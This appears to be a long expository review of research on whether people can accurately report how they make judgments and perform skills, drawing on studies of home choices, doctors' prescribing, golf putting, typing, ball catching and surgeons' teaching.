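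The results surprised other researchers. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which three of them gave. Senior faculty were furthest off, averaging 0.32. But the experts' average prediction about methods, 36%, was almost exactly right.

### Conditions that favored accurate reports

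About half of the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. Someone who always takes the cheaper home can score a perfect 1.0 by saying so. She probably decided on this rule early and kept it in mind, so Ericsson and Simon would also expect her to be able to report it. Her answer is weak evidence about whether people can report weights they never put into words. Reports from people who used several attributes are better evidence, and they were only slightly less accurate.

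The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. This may have helped people notice what they would otherwise have missed, which would fit Morris's idea of turning attention inward. It may also have led some to choose by a rule simple enough to describe, in which case they were accurately reporting a method that the instruction had encouraged. Because everyone received the instruction, the studies can't separate these effects. The decision scientists knew about the instruction when they made their predictions, so it doesn't explain why those predictions were so low.

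The format probably helped too. Each choice came in a table that named all nine attributes, and participants had to wait seven seconds before answering. Few people choose a rental home this way, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute may be harder to notice when nobody has listed it.

Even so, individual accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured explained these differences, including how much insight people believed they had into themselves. So someone who seems sure of her reasons is not necessarily a better source.

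Such a test is hard to shorten or make more natural. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, object that making a hundred or more choices tires people and pushes them toward simple rules. They used a more elaborate statistical model that needs only about a dozen choices. They found that people who knew their weights better were more satisfied with what they chose. But Morris and colleagues found in simulations that their own method needed many choices to estimate one person's weights.

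A low score is hard to interpret when people make fewer choices. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had influenced them most, compared with the 11% expected by chance. People may know very little about how they choose food, but 27 choices may also be too few to show which attribute mattered most. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) examines whether language models can describe the processes behind their own decisions.

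### Doctors and stockbrokers

Psychologists were fitting weights to professional judgments long before this, and Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early work in 1971. Many psychologists concluded that experts know rather little about how they decide. Morris and colleagues, however, call the earlier results mixed, and they include *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) among them.

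A study of British family doctors, *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* by Evans, Harries and colleagues, shows the usual pattern. The researchers gave 35 doctors descriptions of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol. Each description listed 13 facts, and the doctors rated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how much weight each doctor gave each fact, then asked the doctors how much each fact had affected their decisions. They obtained usable weights for 33 doctors and interviews with 34.

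| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it affected their decisions (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings it measurably affected (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 |
| Smoking | 30 | 14 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a fact, but less reliable when they said they had used one. This is almost the reverse of the stocking survey, where shoppers denied an influence that seems to have been real. But nobody had pointed out the stockings' position to the shoppers, while the doctors saw all 13 facts on the screen and knew from their training that most of them mattered. Evans and colleagues suspect that the doctors meant to use these facts but found it too hard to weigh so many at once.

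The evidence from stockbrokers is less one-sided. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked a broker to name the fewest factors on which he could comfortably base a recommendation. The broker chose 11 and gave an elaborate reason for each. He and a colleague then rated 128 invented companies and divided 100 points among the factors to show how much each had mattered. Only six of the 11 had a clear effect of their own on the first broker's ratings. His points were still extremely close to one measure of the factors' importance, but his colleague's were less accurate.

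By another measure, both brokers were far off. The first measure depends on how much the average rating moved when a factor changed, and the second depends roughly on the square of that movement. If one factor moves the rating by 2 points and another by 1, the first measure splits the importance 67 to 33, and the second splits it 80 to 20. A broker who reports 67 and 33 therefore has excellent insight by the first measure but mediocre insight by the second. Slovic preferred the first, partly because it agreed better with what the brokers said. That reason is sound if we assume experts have some insight, but then the agreement can't also be used to prove that they have it.

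Slovic also found that the first broker's interpretation of some factors depended on others. He preferred a high dividend when profit margins were falling but a low one when they were rising. When Slovic showed him a graph of this, the broker explained that a high dividend makes up for poor earnings, whereas a company with good prospects usually keeps its money for growth. He may have been remembering how he had judged the companies, but any broker could have come up with the same explanation from the graph alone. Slovic did not ask an outsider to try.

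The study included only two brokers, so it can't show how well brokers in general understand their own judgments. Slovic and two colleagues were similarly cautious about a later experiment, presenting it in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* as an illustration of the method.

### How much of the poor insight came from the method

A small influence on a doctor's ratings can easily go undetected in 130 cases, so counting only the facts that had a measurable effect exaggerates how many she ignored. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, shows this with a formula that used seven pieces of information to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When he analyzed the formula's predictions the way researchers analyze people's judgments, it seemed to have used only five. A person who made the same predictions and correctly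 reported using all seven would have seemed to overestimate how much information she used.

This can't account for everything the doctors said. They typically rated the influence of family history at 7 out of 10 and that of cholesterol at 9, but the average fitted weights were 0.06 and 0.38. Even if family history had a small effect on most doctors, they rated it much closer to cholesterol in importance than it was.

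Most of the early studies also assumed that everyone judges by adding up weighted facts. A doctor who considers family history only when the cholesterol level is borderline might get a small overall weight for it, and would then seem wrong to say that it sometimes decides the matter. Rakow describes mental health workers who, when offered descriptions of several ways of judging, often chose ones that don't fit a weighted sum. Asking them for fixed weights would have forced them to misdescribe themselves. Morris and colleagues avoided some of this problem by testing for shortcuts, which is probably one reason their participants look better informed. But Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, considered and rejected the idea that the simple weighted model caused the doctors' apparent errors.

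The doctors may have reported which facts they had considered rather than which had influenced their decisions. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 doctors chose which facts to look at before deciding whether to prescribe. Their ratings of how much each fact had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected their decisions. A doctor who reads that a patient's father had a heart attack, thinks about it and then prescribes as she would have anyway will remember having considered it. If she reports it as an influence, she makes the same mistake that the cook may have made about the ham.

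Harries found support both for this explanation and for the idea that doctors' ideal of what a good doctor considers affects what they look at and what they say. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a doctor who believes in checking family history will usually check it. People choosing a home have no textbook to tell them what should matter, which may be another reason they described their weights better.

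In another experiment in the same article, 32 doctors tried to pick out their own policies, meaning the weights they gave to different facts, from a set that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognizing the policies they had stated themselves than those the researchers had fitted to their decisions. So if a doctor doesn't recognize her fitted weights, that is only weak evidence that she doesn't know how she decides, because she may find it hard to recognize her policy in a list of numbers.

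### Judgments made thousands of times

A hundred choices between unfamiliar homes is very little practice compared with twenty years of cooking. The doctors had more relevant experience, but they normally meet and talk to their patients, and may judge a list of 13 facts more deliberately than usual. Neither Slovic nor Evans and colleagues gave an outsider the same cases and decisions, so we can't compare an outsider's account with the expert's own. These studies therefore can't show whether people lose privileged access to a judgment as they practice it.

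A researcher could test this by having the cook salt a few hundred pots of soup while he varied the temperature, acidity, thickness and whether ham would be added later. He would estimate how much weight she gave each factor from the amount of salt she used, and ask her to report those weights herself. The outsider would have to be another experienced cook who had seen every pot and its measurements, because a trainee might do worse only because he knew less about soup.

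The researcher would also need to test people early and late in their training. If practice merges the steps of a judgment, people should lose their advantage over the outsider as they train. But practice also tends to make people more consistent, which raises β and makes their weights easier for anyone to infer from their choices. The outsider could then catch up even if people knew as much about their own judgment as before. To tell whether they had lost any of that knowledge, the researcher would have to check whether their own reports had become less accurate.

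## What skilled performers can and cannot report

Testing the cook's judgment of salt would take hundreds of pots of soup, so psychologists have mostly studied skills that are quicker to measure, such as golf putting. An experienced player takes about ten seconds to line up and play a putt, the short rolling shot that finishes a hole, and researchers can measure the result with a tape measure. Two groups of researchers asked golfers about their putts in different ways. One found that skilled players had less to report than novices, and the other found that they had more to report than weaker players.

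### Describing a putt to a friend

In 2001 the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr compared 16 members of a university golf team with two groups who were new to golf, 16 students and 16 athletes from other sports. Everyone putted 70 times from the same spot and twice along the way listed the steps in a typical putt. After the last putt, Beilock and Carr unexpectedly asked them to describe that putt in enough detail for a friend to repeat it. *When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) reprints the experiment in full.

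| | Steps in a typical putt | Steps in the last putt | Steps in the last putt about movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students new to golf | 5.63 | 7.69 | 5.88 |
| Athletes new to golf | 6.25 | 6.75 | 5.12 |
| Golf team | 8.44 | 5.56 | 3.63 |

The golf team listed the most steps for a typical putt and the fewest for the one they had just made. Beilock and Carr call this expertise-induced amnesia and attribute it to the kind of merging Anderson described. Team members know a lot about putting but don't need to think about it while they putt, so they remember few of the details. Beginners still have to think about their feet, grip and swing, and remember doing so.

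Repetition could also have caused the difference, since a golfer who has made the same putt 69 times no longer needs to judge the slope. Beilock and Carr therefore reanalyzed the lists without steps like judging the slope, and the pattern remained. In a second experiment, they had 36 experienced golfers and 36 beginners putt from nine different spots. Half of each group used a putter with an S-shaped, oddly weighted shaft. The experimenter asked everyone, without warning, to describe a putt they had just made. Later, the experimenter told them to pay close attention to another putt, which they then described.

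| | Steps described without warning | Steps described after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners, normal putter | 9.28 | 9.78 |
| Beginners, distorted putter | 9.11 | 9.83 |
| Experienced golfers, normal putter | 7.11 | 8.60 |
| Experienced golfers, distorted putter | 11.89 | 11.78 |

The distorted putter seems to have made the experienced golfers think about their stroke again, and they described more steps than any other group. It made almost no difference to the beginners, who presumably had to think about their stroke with either putter. The warning helped the experienced golfers with normal putters describe more steps, but still fewer than the other groups.

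Beilock, Wierenga and Carr (2002), in *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, looked for more direct evidence of where the golfers' attention was. They had golfers listen for a target word while putting, then tested their memory for the words they had heard. With a normal putter, experienced golfers putted as well while listening as they did without the second task. They remembered more of the words than novices did but less about their putts. With the distorted putter, they remembered their putts in detail, but they remembered fewer words and putted less accurately while listening. These results make it unlikely that experts gave short descriptions only because they didn't bother to mention the obvious.

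### Thinking aloud on the green

Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, object that Beilock and Carr asked golfers for instructions rather than for their thoughts. They instead had 52 golfers think aloud, after a warm-up of 15 to 20 minutes. Half had an average handicap of about 4 and the other half about 23. A handicap is roughly how many more strokes a player needs to finish a course than a very good player does. The golfers putted from one and two meters, twice from each spot before moving on, and talked from the moment they picked up the first ball.

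The more skilled golfers voiced 5.97 task-related thoughts per putt, compared with 4.08 for the less skilled. They also voiced about twice as many thoughts about judging the putt and planning where to send the ball. Both groups voiced only about one thought per putt about how to move, with no reliable difference.

The golfers voiced more thoughts on harder putts. When the distance doubled, the more skilled golfers went from 5.58 thoughts per putt to 6.37, and the less skilled from 3.93 to 4.24. The more skilled golfers voiced fewer thoughts when they repeated a putt, with 6.31 on the first putt from a spot and 5.64 on the second. The less skilled golfers' total didn't reliably change between the two putts.

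Arsal and colleagues also had the golfers putt silently on a fifth of the trials. The golfers took longer when they talked but holed about as many putts, so thinking aloud probably didn't disrupt their stroke. The difference between the groups is less certain. The more skilled golfers took about 22% longer over their putts, which gave them more time to talk, although they may have taken longer partly because they talked more. The experimenter also knew which golfers were more skilled and, as Arsal and colleagues acknowledge, may have unintentionally encouraged them to say more.

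### Why the counts differ

The two studies found similar results for skilled golfers, who averaged 5.56 steps in Beilock and Carr's first experiment and 5.97 thoughts in Arsal's. The results differ mainly for the comparison groups. Beilock and Carr's novices were new to golf, while Arsal's less skilled golfers had played for almost six years on average. A golfer with six years' practice may have stopped thinking about his grip but not yet learned to read a slope, so he may have less to report than either a beginner or an expert. If so, the amount people can report falls in the first years of practice and rises again later, but nobody has followed the same golfers long enough to find out.

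What people report also depends on the question they are asked. One of Beilock and Carr's experts wrote a list that included placing the putter behind the ball, looking at the target and taking the putter back. Arsal and colleagues point out that an onlooker could have written most of the list. They consider such lists explanations, Ericsson and Simon's third level of report, and doubt that they reveal anything about what golfers think while putting. This is a fair criticism of the lists as records of thought. But Beilock and Carr asked the same question in every condition, so its wording can't explain why experienced golfers wrote more after a warning or with a strange putter. A friend might need extra instructions for a strange putter, but wouldn't need them just because the golfer had been warned to pay attention.

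Repetition probably also explains part of the difference. If skilled golfers have less to say after repeating a putt once, they should have much less to say after 69 repetitions. Arsal and colleagues discuss an experiment by Toner and Moran in which 18 expert golfers made the same putt 15 times before saying what they were thinking. The golfers reported about two thoughts each, most often that they were just looking at the target. They had no warm-up in thinking aloud, which may be another reason they said so little.

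On a real green, players have to judge a new slope for nearly every putt. Shaw, Birch and Runswick (2020), in *An in-situ examination of cognitive processes in professional and amateur golfers*, had 12 touring professionals and 12 amateur club golfers think aloud on a steep green, with a new putt each time. The groups made a similar number of remarks overall, but the professionals talked more about planning (an average of 8.81 remarks, compared with 5.36 for the amateurs) and less about technique (2.64, compared with 4.53).

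This resembles Beilock and Carr's finding that experts mention movement less, and Arsal's finding that they plan more. But planning and technique can be hard to tell apart, as Shaw and colleagues acknowledge. They coded "about half a swing" as technique, while Arsal and colleagues treated "more strength into my swing" as part of planning the putt. Shaw's two coders agreed on about 83% of the statements they both coded.

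### Whether experts stop controlling their movements

Beilock and Carr conclude that practice automates putting. In their view, skilled golfers putt without attending to each movement, and perform worse if they try to. Arsal and colleagues instead follow Ericsson and Kintsch's 1995 theory. According to that theory, people let everyday tasks such as tying their shoelaces become automatic because they have no reason to get better at them. Experts want to keep improving, so they resist automation and keep the ability to watch and adjust what they do.

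Arsal and colleagues consider the greater number of thoughts among skilled golfers evidence for the second view. But they also write that both theories predict more planning by skilled people, so the additional planning fits either one. The theories differ on the control of movement, and the two groups in the experiment said equally little about it.

Experiments on attention test the disagreement better. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, Beilock, Carr and colleagues had 21 experienced golfers putt under two conditions. In one, the golfers said "stop" at the exact moment the putter came to rest. In the other, they said "tone" whenever they heard a particular tone. They missed the target by an average of 19.44 cm when monitoring the putter, 13.74 cm when listening for the tone, and 15.09 cm in earlier practice. Speaking can't explain the difference between the two conditions,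 since both required it.

The same article reports an experiment in which soccer players dribbled around cones. Experts dribbled better with their stronger foot when they were distracted, but better with their weaker foot when they paid attention to it. Novices dribbled better with either foot when they paid attention to what they were doing. So even within the same person, attention seems to interfere mainly with well-practiced movements.

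Toner and Moran, however, found that expert golfers putted no worse when asked to correct a flaw in their own technique. Arsal and colleagues note that these golfers chose what to attend to, whereas Beilock and colleagues told theirs what to attend to. This may explain the different results, because few golfers would naturally attend to the moment the putter stops moving. If so, experts can still deliberately control parts of their stroke, but an experimenter who picks the part for them is likely to disrupt the stroke.

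Pressure can have a similar effect. In another of Beilock and Carr's experiments, people putted 270 times and then tried to win money for themselves and a partner. Most got worse, but those who had practiced in front of a video camera, expecting golf teachers to watch the recording, did slightly better. Beilock and Carr suggest that pressure makes people monitor their movements, and that the camera had accustomed this group to doing so. *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking* argues that pressure can also distract people or harm performance in other ways. In her thesis, Beilock agrees that distraction matters for some tasks. In her experiments on mental arithmetic, pressure harmed performance on difficult problems that people had not practiced, but not on those they had practiced many times.

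### Typing without knowing where the keys are

Researchers can check what typists say against a record of their typing, whereas counting golfers' thoughts shows only how much golfers report, not whether it is true. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, asked skilled typists to fill in the letters on a drawing of a blank keyboard. The typists placed only about 15 of the 26 letters (57%) correctly. When the researchers asked about one key at a time, accuracy rose to 79%, still well below the typists' 94% accuracy in ordinary typing.

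Typists who can't say where all the keys are may never have been able to. Gordon Logan, who proposed the theory that practice replaces calculation with recall, remembers having to memorize the keyboard in a typing class as a boy, but many people now pick up typing by trial and error. He, Snyder and colleagues trained people on a Dvorak keyboard, which has a different layout. Once the trainees could type reasonably well on it, they could place an average of only 17 letters (Vanderbilt University, 2013). They had never learned all the positions in a form they could report, so the gaps in their knowledge didn't come from long practice.

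The form of the question also mattered in the experiment. Typists placed more letters when asked about one key at a time, which supports Shanks and St. John's warning that an open question can miss some of what people know. A typist who has just placed a letter wrongly could still use her skill to find it, by putting a finger on the key and looking.

Typists can also be wrong about what they have just done. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010), Logan and Matthew Crump had typists copy words while a program occasionally corrected their mistakes on the screen or inserted mistakes into words they had typed correctly. The typists tended to take credit for the corrections and accept blame for the inserted mistakes.

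Typists normally slow down just after hitting a wrong key, and these typists did so even when the program had hidden the mistake. They didn't slow down after a mistake the program had inserted. So they had processed information about which keys they had pressed, but they based their reports on the screen, much like the people in choice blindness experiments who explained the photograph in front of them. In Vogel's cursor experiment, by contrast, people trusted where the cursor had gone more than the face on display. People asked about their own actions may use whichever evidence is easiest to see, even when it is misleading.

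Typists' own reports about their attention give a rather different impression. In *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, Rieger and Bart (2016) asked ten-finger typists and typists with improvised methods how they noticed mistakes. The ten-finger typists reported relying more on touch and the feel of their movements to detect errors, but not paying more attention to these sensations in general. Rieger and Bart suggest that such sensations mostly stay outside conscious control until something goes wrong. They may be right, but Logan and Crump's typists could be misled by what the screen showed, even about errors their fingers had reacted to. Rieger and Bart had no record of errors to check the reports against.

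### Catching a ball

Someone running to catch a high ball has to decide within a second or so whether to go forward or back. One way to do this depends on the angle at which she looks up at the ball. Suppose the ball will take T seconds to return to eye level and moves toward her at a steady horizontal speed v. If she is standing where it will come down, then after t seconds its height above her eyes is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from her is v(T − t). Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the angle:

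tan(angle) = gt / 2v

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, at least if air resistance is small enough to ignore. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will go over her head, and if its rise slows, the ball will fall in front of her. She can reach the ball by running so that the tangent keeps rising steadily, without working out where the ball will land. For a ball that is in the air for 3 seconds and approaches at 10 meters per second, the angles look like this:

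| Where she stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ball comes down | 26° | 44° | 56° just before the catch |
| 5 meters too far forward | 33° | 63° | The ball has passed overhead |
| 5 meters too far back | 21° | 33° | 0°, with the ball in front of her |

Films of people running to catch balls fit this strategy well. But in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (2010), Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes found that most people could not describe how their gaze would move during a catch. Many could not recognize the right description just after catching a ball, and some confidently chose descriptions of gaze movements that would have guaranteed a miss. For example, a catcher's gaze goes up and then down when the ball falls short, as the last row of the table shows, but people may think this happens during a catch because the ball itself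 goes up and then down.

An outsider clearly knows better here, because anyone who has done the calculation can correct the catcher. The catcher also differs from the cook, whose advice about tasting salt at the sides of the tongue may have guided her when she was learning. Hardly anyone learns to catch from instructions about angles, so catchers probably never had a description to forget. Those who gave wrong answers had most likely reasoned from the path of the ball, and their mistaken theory didn't hurt their catching because they weren't using it.

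Catchers in the experiment may still have been aware of some of what guided them. A fielder might notice that the ball is climbing too fast and know that she must run back, yet be unable to describe her gaze. Shanks and St. John would probably ask whether the questions covered the information in the form she had used. But many people also failed to recognize a description of their gaze, which is easier than producing one.

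### Small sums

Mental arithmetic leaves little evidence of how people do it, only the time they take to answer. When asked how they know that 3 plus 2 is 5, most adults say they just know it. This fits Logan's theory, which holds that with practice people come to remember the answer instead of calculating it.

Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot question this in *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (2013). They timed adults adding pairs of numbers from 1 to 4 and found that answers took roughly 20 milliseconds longer for each unit increase in either number. Apart from sums of two equal numbers, which people tend to answer faster, this is what one would expect if adults still counted to the answer as children do. On this view, practice has sped up the counting instead of replacing it, and the steps go by too quickly to notice.

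If Barrouillet and Thevenot are right, a person who says "I just know" is accurate about what passed through her attention but wrong about how she got the answer. Ericsson and Simon would expect her to leave the steps out, because steps of 20 milliseconds are far too quick to report. The people who told Hamilton and Sanford that they had recited letters were describing much slower steps.

Yalin Chen and Jamie Campbell replied in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition* (2018) that the evidence for fast counting is weak. Larger sums could take longer to remember, for instance because people come across them less often or confuse them more easily with other sums. A counting procedure should work for any small sum, so practicing some sums should also make people faster at others. Campbell and his colleagues had found no such benefit for sums without a zero.

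The lack of transfer is a good argument against a general counting procedure, though perhaps not a decisive one. Adults have been adding small numbers for decades, so a little more practice may not make the procedure noticeably faster. For now it seems more likely that most adults remember these answers, but their saying so adds little support, because they would probably say it even if they were counting.

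### Whether describing a skill harms it

If attending to a practiced movement can disrupt it, describing the movement might too. Two psychologists tested this in 2008 with 40 golfers of fairly low skill and 40 who were somewhat better. Everyone putted from 183 cm until they had holed three in a row. For the next five minutes, some described what they remembered of putting while others did an unrelated verbal task. Then everyone tried to hole three in a row again. Among the better golfers, those who had described their putting needed twice as many putts as those who had not. Describing had no reliable effect on the less skilled golfers.

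The researchers suggested that putting a movement into words might interfere with the memory that controls it, or might lead people to keep thinking about its parts when they putt again. The second explanation would fit the effect of having to say "stop." The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and it provides little evidence about real experts, because even the better group reported averaging 42.5 strokes over nine holes, where a very good player might take 36.

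A later experiment with 80 people who had never played golf makes the effect look less dependable. Half practiced from far away and missed often, which usually leads people to try out ideas about how to putt. The others practiced from close up and rarely missed, so they had less reason to think about their technique. Some people in each group then spent three minutes writing about their putting, and everyone putted 40 times from a new distance.

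Describing the skill reliably harmed only the people who had missed often, and the harm was small. If describing mainly harms skills that run without words, it should have hurt the people who rarely missed. Among those who had missed often, those who wrote descriptions had been slightly better beforehand but then holed 28.8 putts on average, against 30.5 for those who hadn't written. When the researchers estimated how well each person should have done from the new distance, the overall harm was small enough to be due to chance.

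Thinking aloud seems less likely to disrupt putting than describing the stroke in detail, since Arsal's golfers holed about as many putts while thinking aloud as they did without it. They talked mostly about the putt ahead, and nobody asked them to break their stroke into steps. A researcher who also wants a full description of the movement can ask for it after the last putt, when it can no longer affect the putting.

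### Plans and movements

Arsal and colleagues cite a third account of skill that might reconcile the other two. In *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016), Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain propose that experts use more conscious control for the strategic parts of a task and less for the movements. Movements need less attention because they involve "relatively stable relations." A driver presses the brake in much the same way each time but has to keep working out what the other cars will do. If they are right, skilled people might be able to report their plans but not how they carry them out.

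Much of the evidence suggests that skilled performers can say more about the task than about how they carry it out. Skilled golfers talk about slope and distance but say little about their hands. A typist knows which word she is typing but can't say where all the letters are on the keyboard. A fielder knows she is trying to reach the ball but not how she controls her run.

The division has several exceptions, however. Experienced golfers could describe their movements in detail when they used a strange putter, so people can sometimes report how they carry out a movement. Deciding whether to run forward or back seems like part of a plan, yet catchers can't say how they decide. And if adults do add small numbers by counting, they use a procedure they can't report even though it involves no bodily movement.

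Whether something has changed since the last attempt may better predict what people can report. A golfer has to think about a new slope, a longer putt or a bent putter, but she can repeat a familiar putt with less thought. One would also expect this if practice merges rules only for situations that keep coming up. Catching may fit this pattern too, even though no two balls fly in quite the same way, because the relation between the angle of gaze and the landing point is the same for every ball. A fielder can rely on that relation without ever having put it into words.

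This suggests that a trainee would learn more by having the cook think aloud while making an unfamiliar soup than while making the lentil soup she makes every week. She might notice that the new stock is saltier than her usual one and say that she is adding less salt. But a new soup could also make her salt differently, as the bent putter made golfers putt differently. Her account might then be accurate without telling the trainee how she salts the lentil soup.

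## What experts leave out when they explain their work

Apprentices can rarely choose an unfamiliar task for an expert to talk through. They mostly learn from what the expert says during ordinary work, and many surgeons still teach this way. In some of these lessons that researchers recorded, even very good teachers left out much of what a learner needs.

### Surgeons teaching a procedure

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, to junior doctors with little experience of the procedure. All three surgeons had a reputation as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think out loud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could, then compared the recordings with a list of 26 essential steps and a list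 of decisions.

| | Steps mentioned | Steps they explained how to do | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The article gives the number of decisions as both 14 and 16. The percentages fit 16 better, which would mean the surgeons mentioned about seven, four and six decisions.

The first two columns differ because a surgeon can say that the tube is going around a bend in the bowel without saying how she steers it. Skilled golfers similarly say little about their hands.

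Studies of other procedures found similar gaps. In 2012, Clark, Sullivan and others reported that trauma surgeons who described from memory how to place a temporary shunt in a leg artery left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. On average they left out 10 of the 14 pieces of medical knowledge on the researchers' list, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They explained how to perform only 3.6 of the actions.

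### Where the full list comes from

These percentages depend on a complete list of steps, which the researchers also had to get from surgeons. For the colonoscopy, they interviewed the same three surgeons at greater length after the lessons. For the cricothyrotomy, they brought in three more surgeons. So the studies compare one set of reports with another, and Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they found no established standard to use instead. Only one person analyzed the interviews.

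A list of steps pooled from several experts' accounts can make each expert look less informative than they are. Suppose three cooks each take eight steps to season a soup, four shared by all three and four unique to each cook. A researcher who interviews all three will list 16 steps, so a cook who describes everything she does will score only 50%. Sullivan and colleagues probably reduced this problem by leaving out steps they considered merely supportive. A pooled list can also make experts look more informative than they are, because it omits any step that all of them take but none can report.

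Sullivan and colleagues say experts leave out steps because practice has automated them, so that experts have "literally lost access" to those steps. This is too strong, since the surgeons supplied the missing steps themselves in the interviews. They either remembered the steps with some help or worked them out during the questioning.

### Three reasons for leaving something out

An expert may leave out a step because she can't retrieve it, because she thinks it is obvious, or because she wants to be brief. The cook might not mention how the broth looks on the spoon because she has never noticed that she relies on it. She might not mention stirring before she tastes because she assumes everyone does it. And she might not mention different kinds of salt because the trainee already has enough to remember. If the trainee asks good questions, he will probably learn about the stirring and the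 salt, but maybe never about how the broth looks.

The colonoscopy lists seem to mix these cases. Two of the steps are getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might well think too obvious to mention. Judging how hard one can push without causing harm sounds more like something that practice makes difficult to report. The choice of wire loop for removing a growth may never have come up if the patient had no growths. Sullivan and colleagues published only the totals, so readers can't tell which kinds of item the surgeons tended to miss.

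The cricothyrotomy study provides a rough test of whether the surgeons left items out to be brief. After the lessons, they described the procedure again to an interviewer, at first without prompting. They gave about 20 of the 46 items on the list, compared with about 18 during the lessons. They added little even though they no longer had to worry about overloading a learner, so brevity probably explains few of the omissions.

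Prompting then raised the average from 20 items to 31. The surgeons may have thought some of the 11 extra items too obvious to mention until the questions showed how much detail the interviewer wanted. *Creation of a universal language for surgical procedures using the step-by-step framework* favors this kind of explanation, noting that information about an operation becomes self-evident to experts. But a question can also remind a surgeon of a step she had forgotten, or lead her to work out one she doesn't remember taking.

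The other 15 items are the best evidence that the surgeons couldn't retrieve some of what they knew. But some of these items may describe things these surgeons don't do, because other surgeons helped write the list. Researchers could check the actions on the list against film of the surgeons operating, but film doesn't show decisions.

### Interviewing experts step by step

The long interviews behind these lists belong to a family of methods called cognitive task analysis, which aims to uncover the thinking behind skilled work as well as the visible actions. With the cook, the whole process might go like this:

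| Step | What the researcher does | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Break down the task | Asks for the main stages of making the soup | Mostly general knowledge |
| Walk through a past case | Asks about one soup that nearly went wrong | Memory of that soup, and of how she has told the story since |
| Probe for cues | Asks what she noticed just before she stopped salting | Memory, if she noticed anything |
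| Probe for alternatives | Asks what she would have done without the ham | Inference |
| Replay video | Stops the film and asks what she was thinking | Memory or inference |
| Combine several experts | Interviews other cooks and merges the answers | How much the cooks differ |
| Test on novices | Has trainees cook from the finished list | Whether the list is a good guide |

Walking through a past case probably helps an expert's memory the most. It gives the expert specific sights and events to recall, much like the long interviews that helped students remember choosing a face. It also makes answering with a general rule harder. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) describes building a timeline of the case during the interview. Her team used doctors' accounts of real cases to train pediatricians to recognize sepsis, a life-threatening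 reaction to infection. They also listed the cues that experienced doctors look for, such as signs of poor blood flow in the hands and feet.

Follow-up questions can help an expert remember or lead her to infer, depending on the wording. She can answer "what else did you consider?" from memory, but "what else could you have done?" prompts her to think of something new. Video has a similar weakness, because a cook who sees her own hand pause over the pot could either remember a thought or invent one.

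Interviewing more experts fills gaps, but researchers disagree about how many they need. Sullivan and colleagues chose three because work in other fields suggested that two to five were enough. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* calls for more than 15 in most cases and allows three to six months. Some teams then send a draft back to the experts until they agree on it. Agreement makes a list more useful for teaching, but it is weaker evidence about how the experts think, since they may all have learned from the same textbooks.

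Trials with novices are encouraging but hard to interpret. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a review, found five studies that measured what trainees knew before and after such training, and all five reported an improvement. But none had a comparison group, and almost any training should teach people something. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that lessons based on these interviews have usually also been better designed than the lessons they were compared with, so the design may account for some of the benefit. Even if the list itself helps trainees, the experts may not work the way it describes.

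### Testing stated rules on new cases

Researchers can avoid comparing reports with other reports by testing how well someone would do by following what the expert said. In 1980 Michalski and Chilausky, in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, did this with rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. For one set of rules, plant pathologists described how they made their diagnoses. For the other, a computer program searched 290 diagnosed cases for combinations of features that distinguished 15 diseases. The researchers then tried both sets on 340 new cases. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, give these results:

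| | Rules the experts stated | Rules the program learned |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

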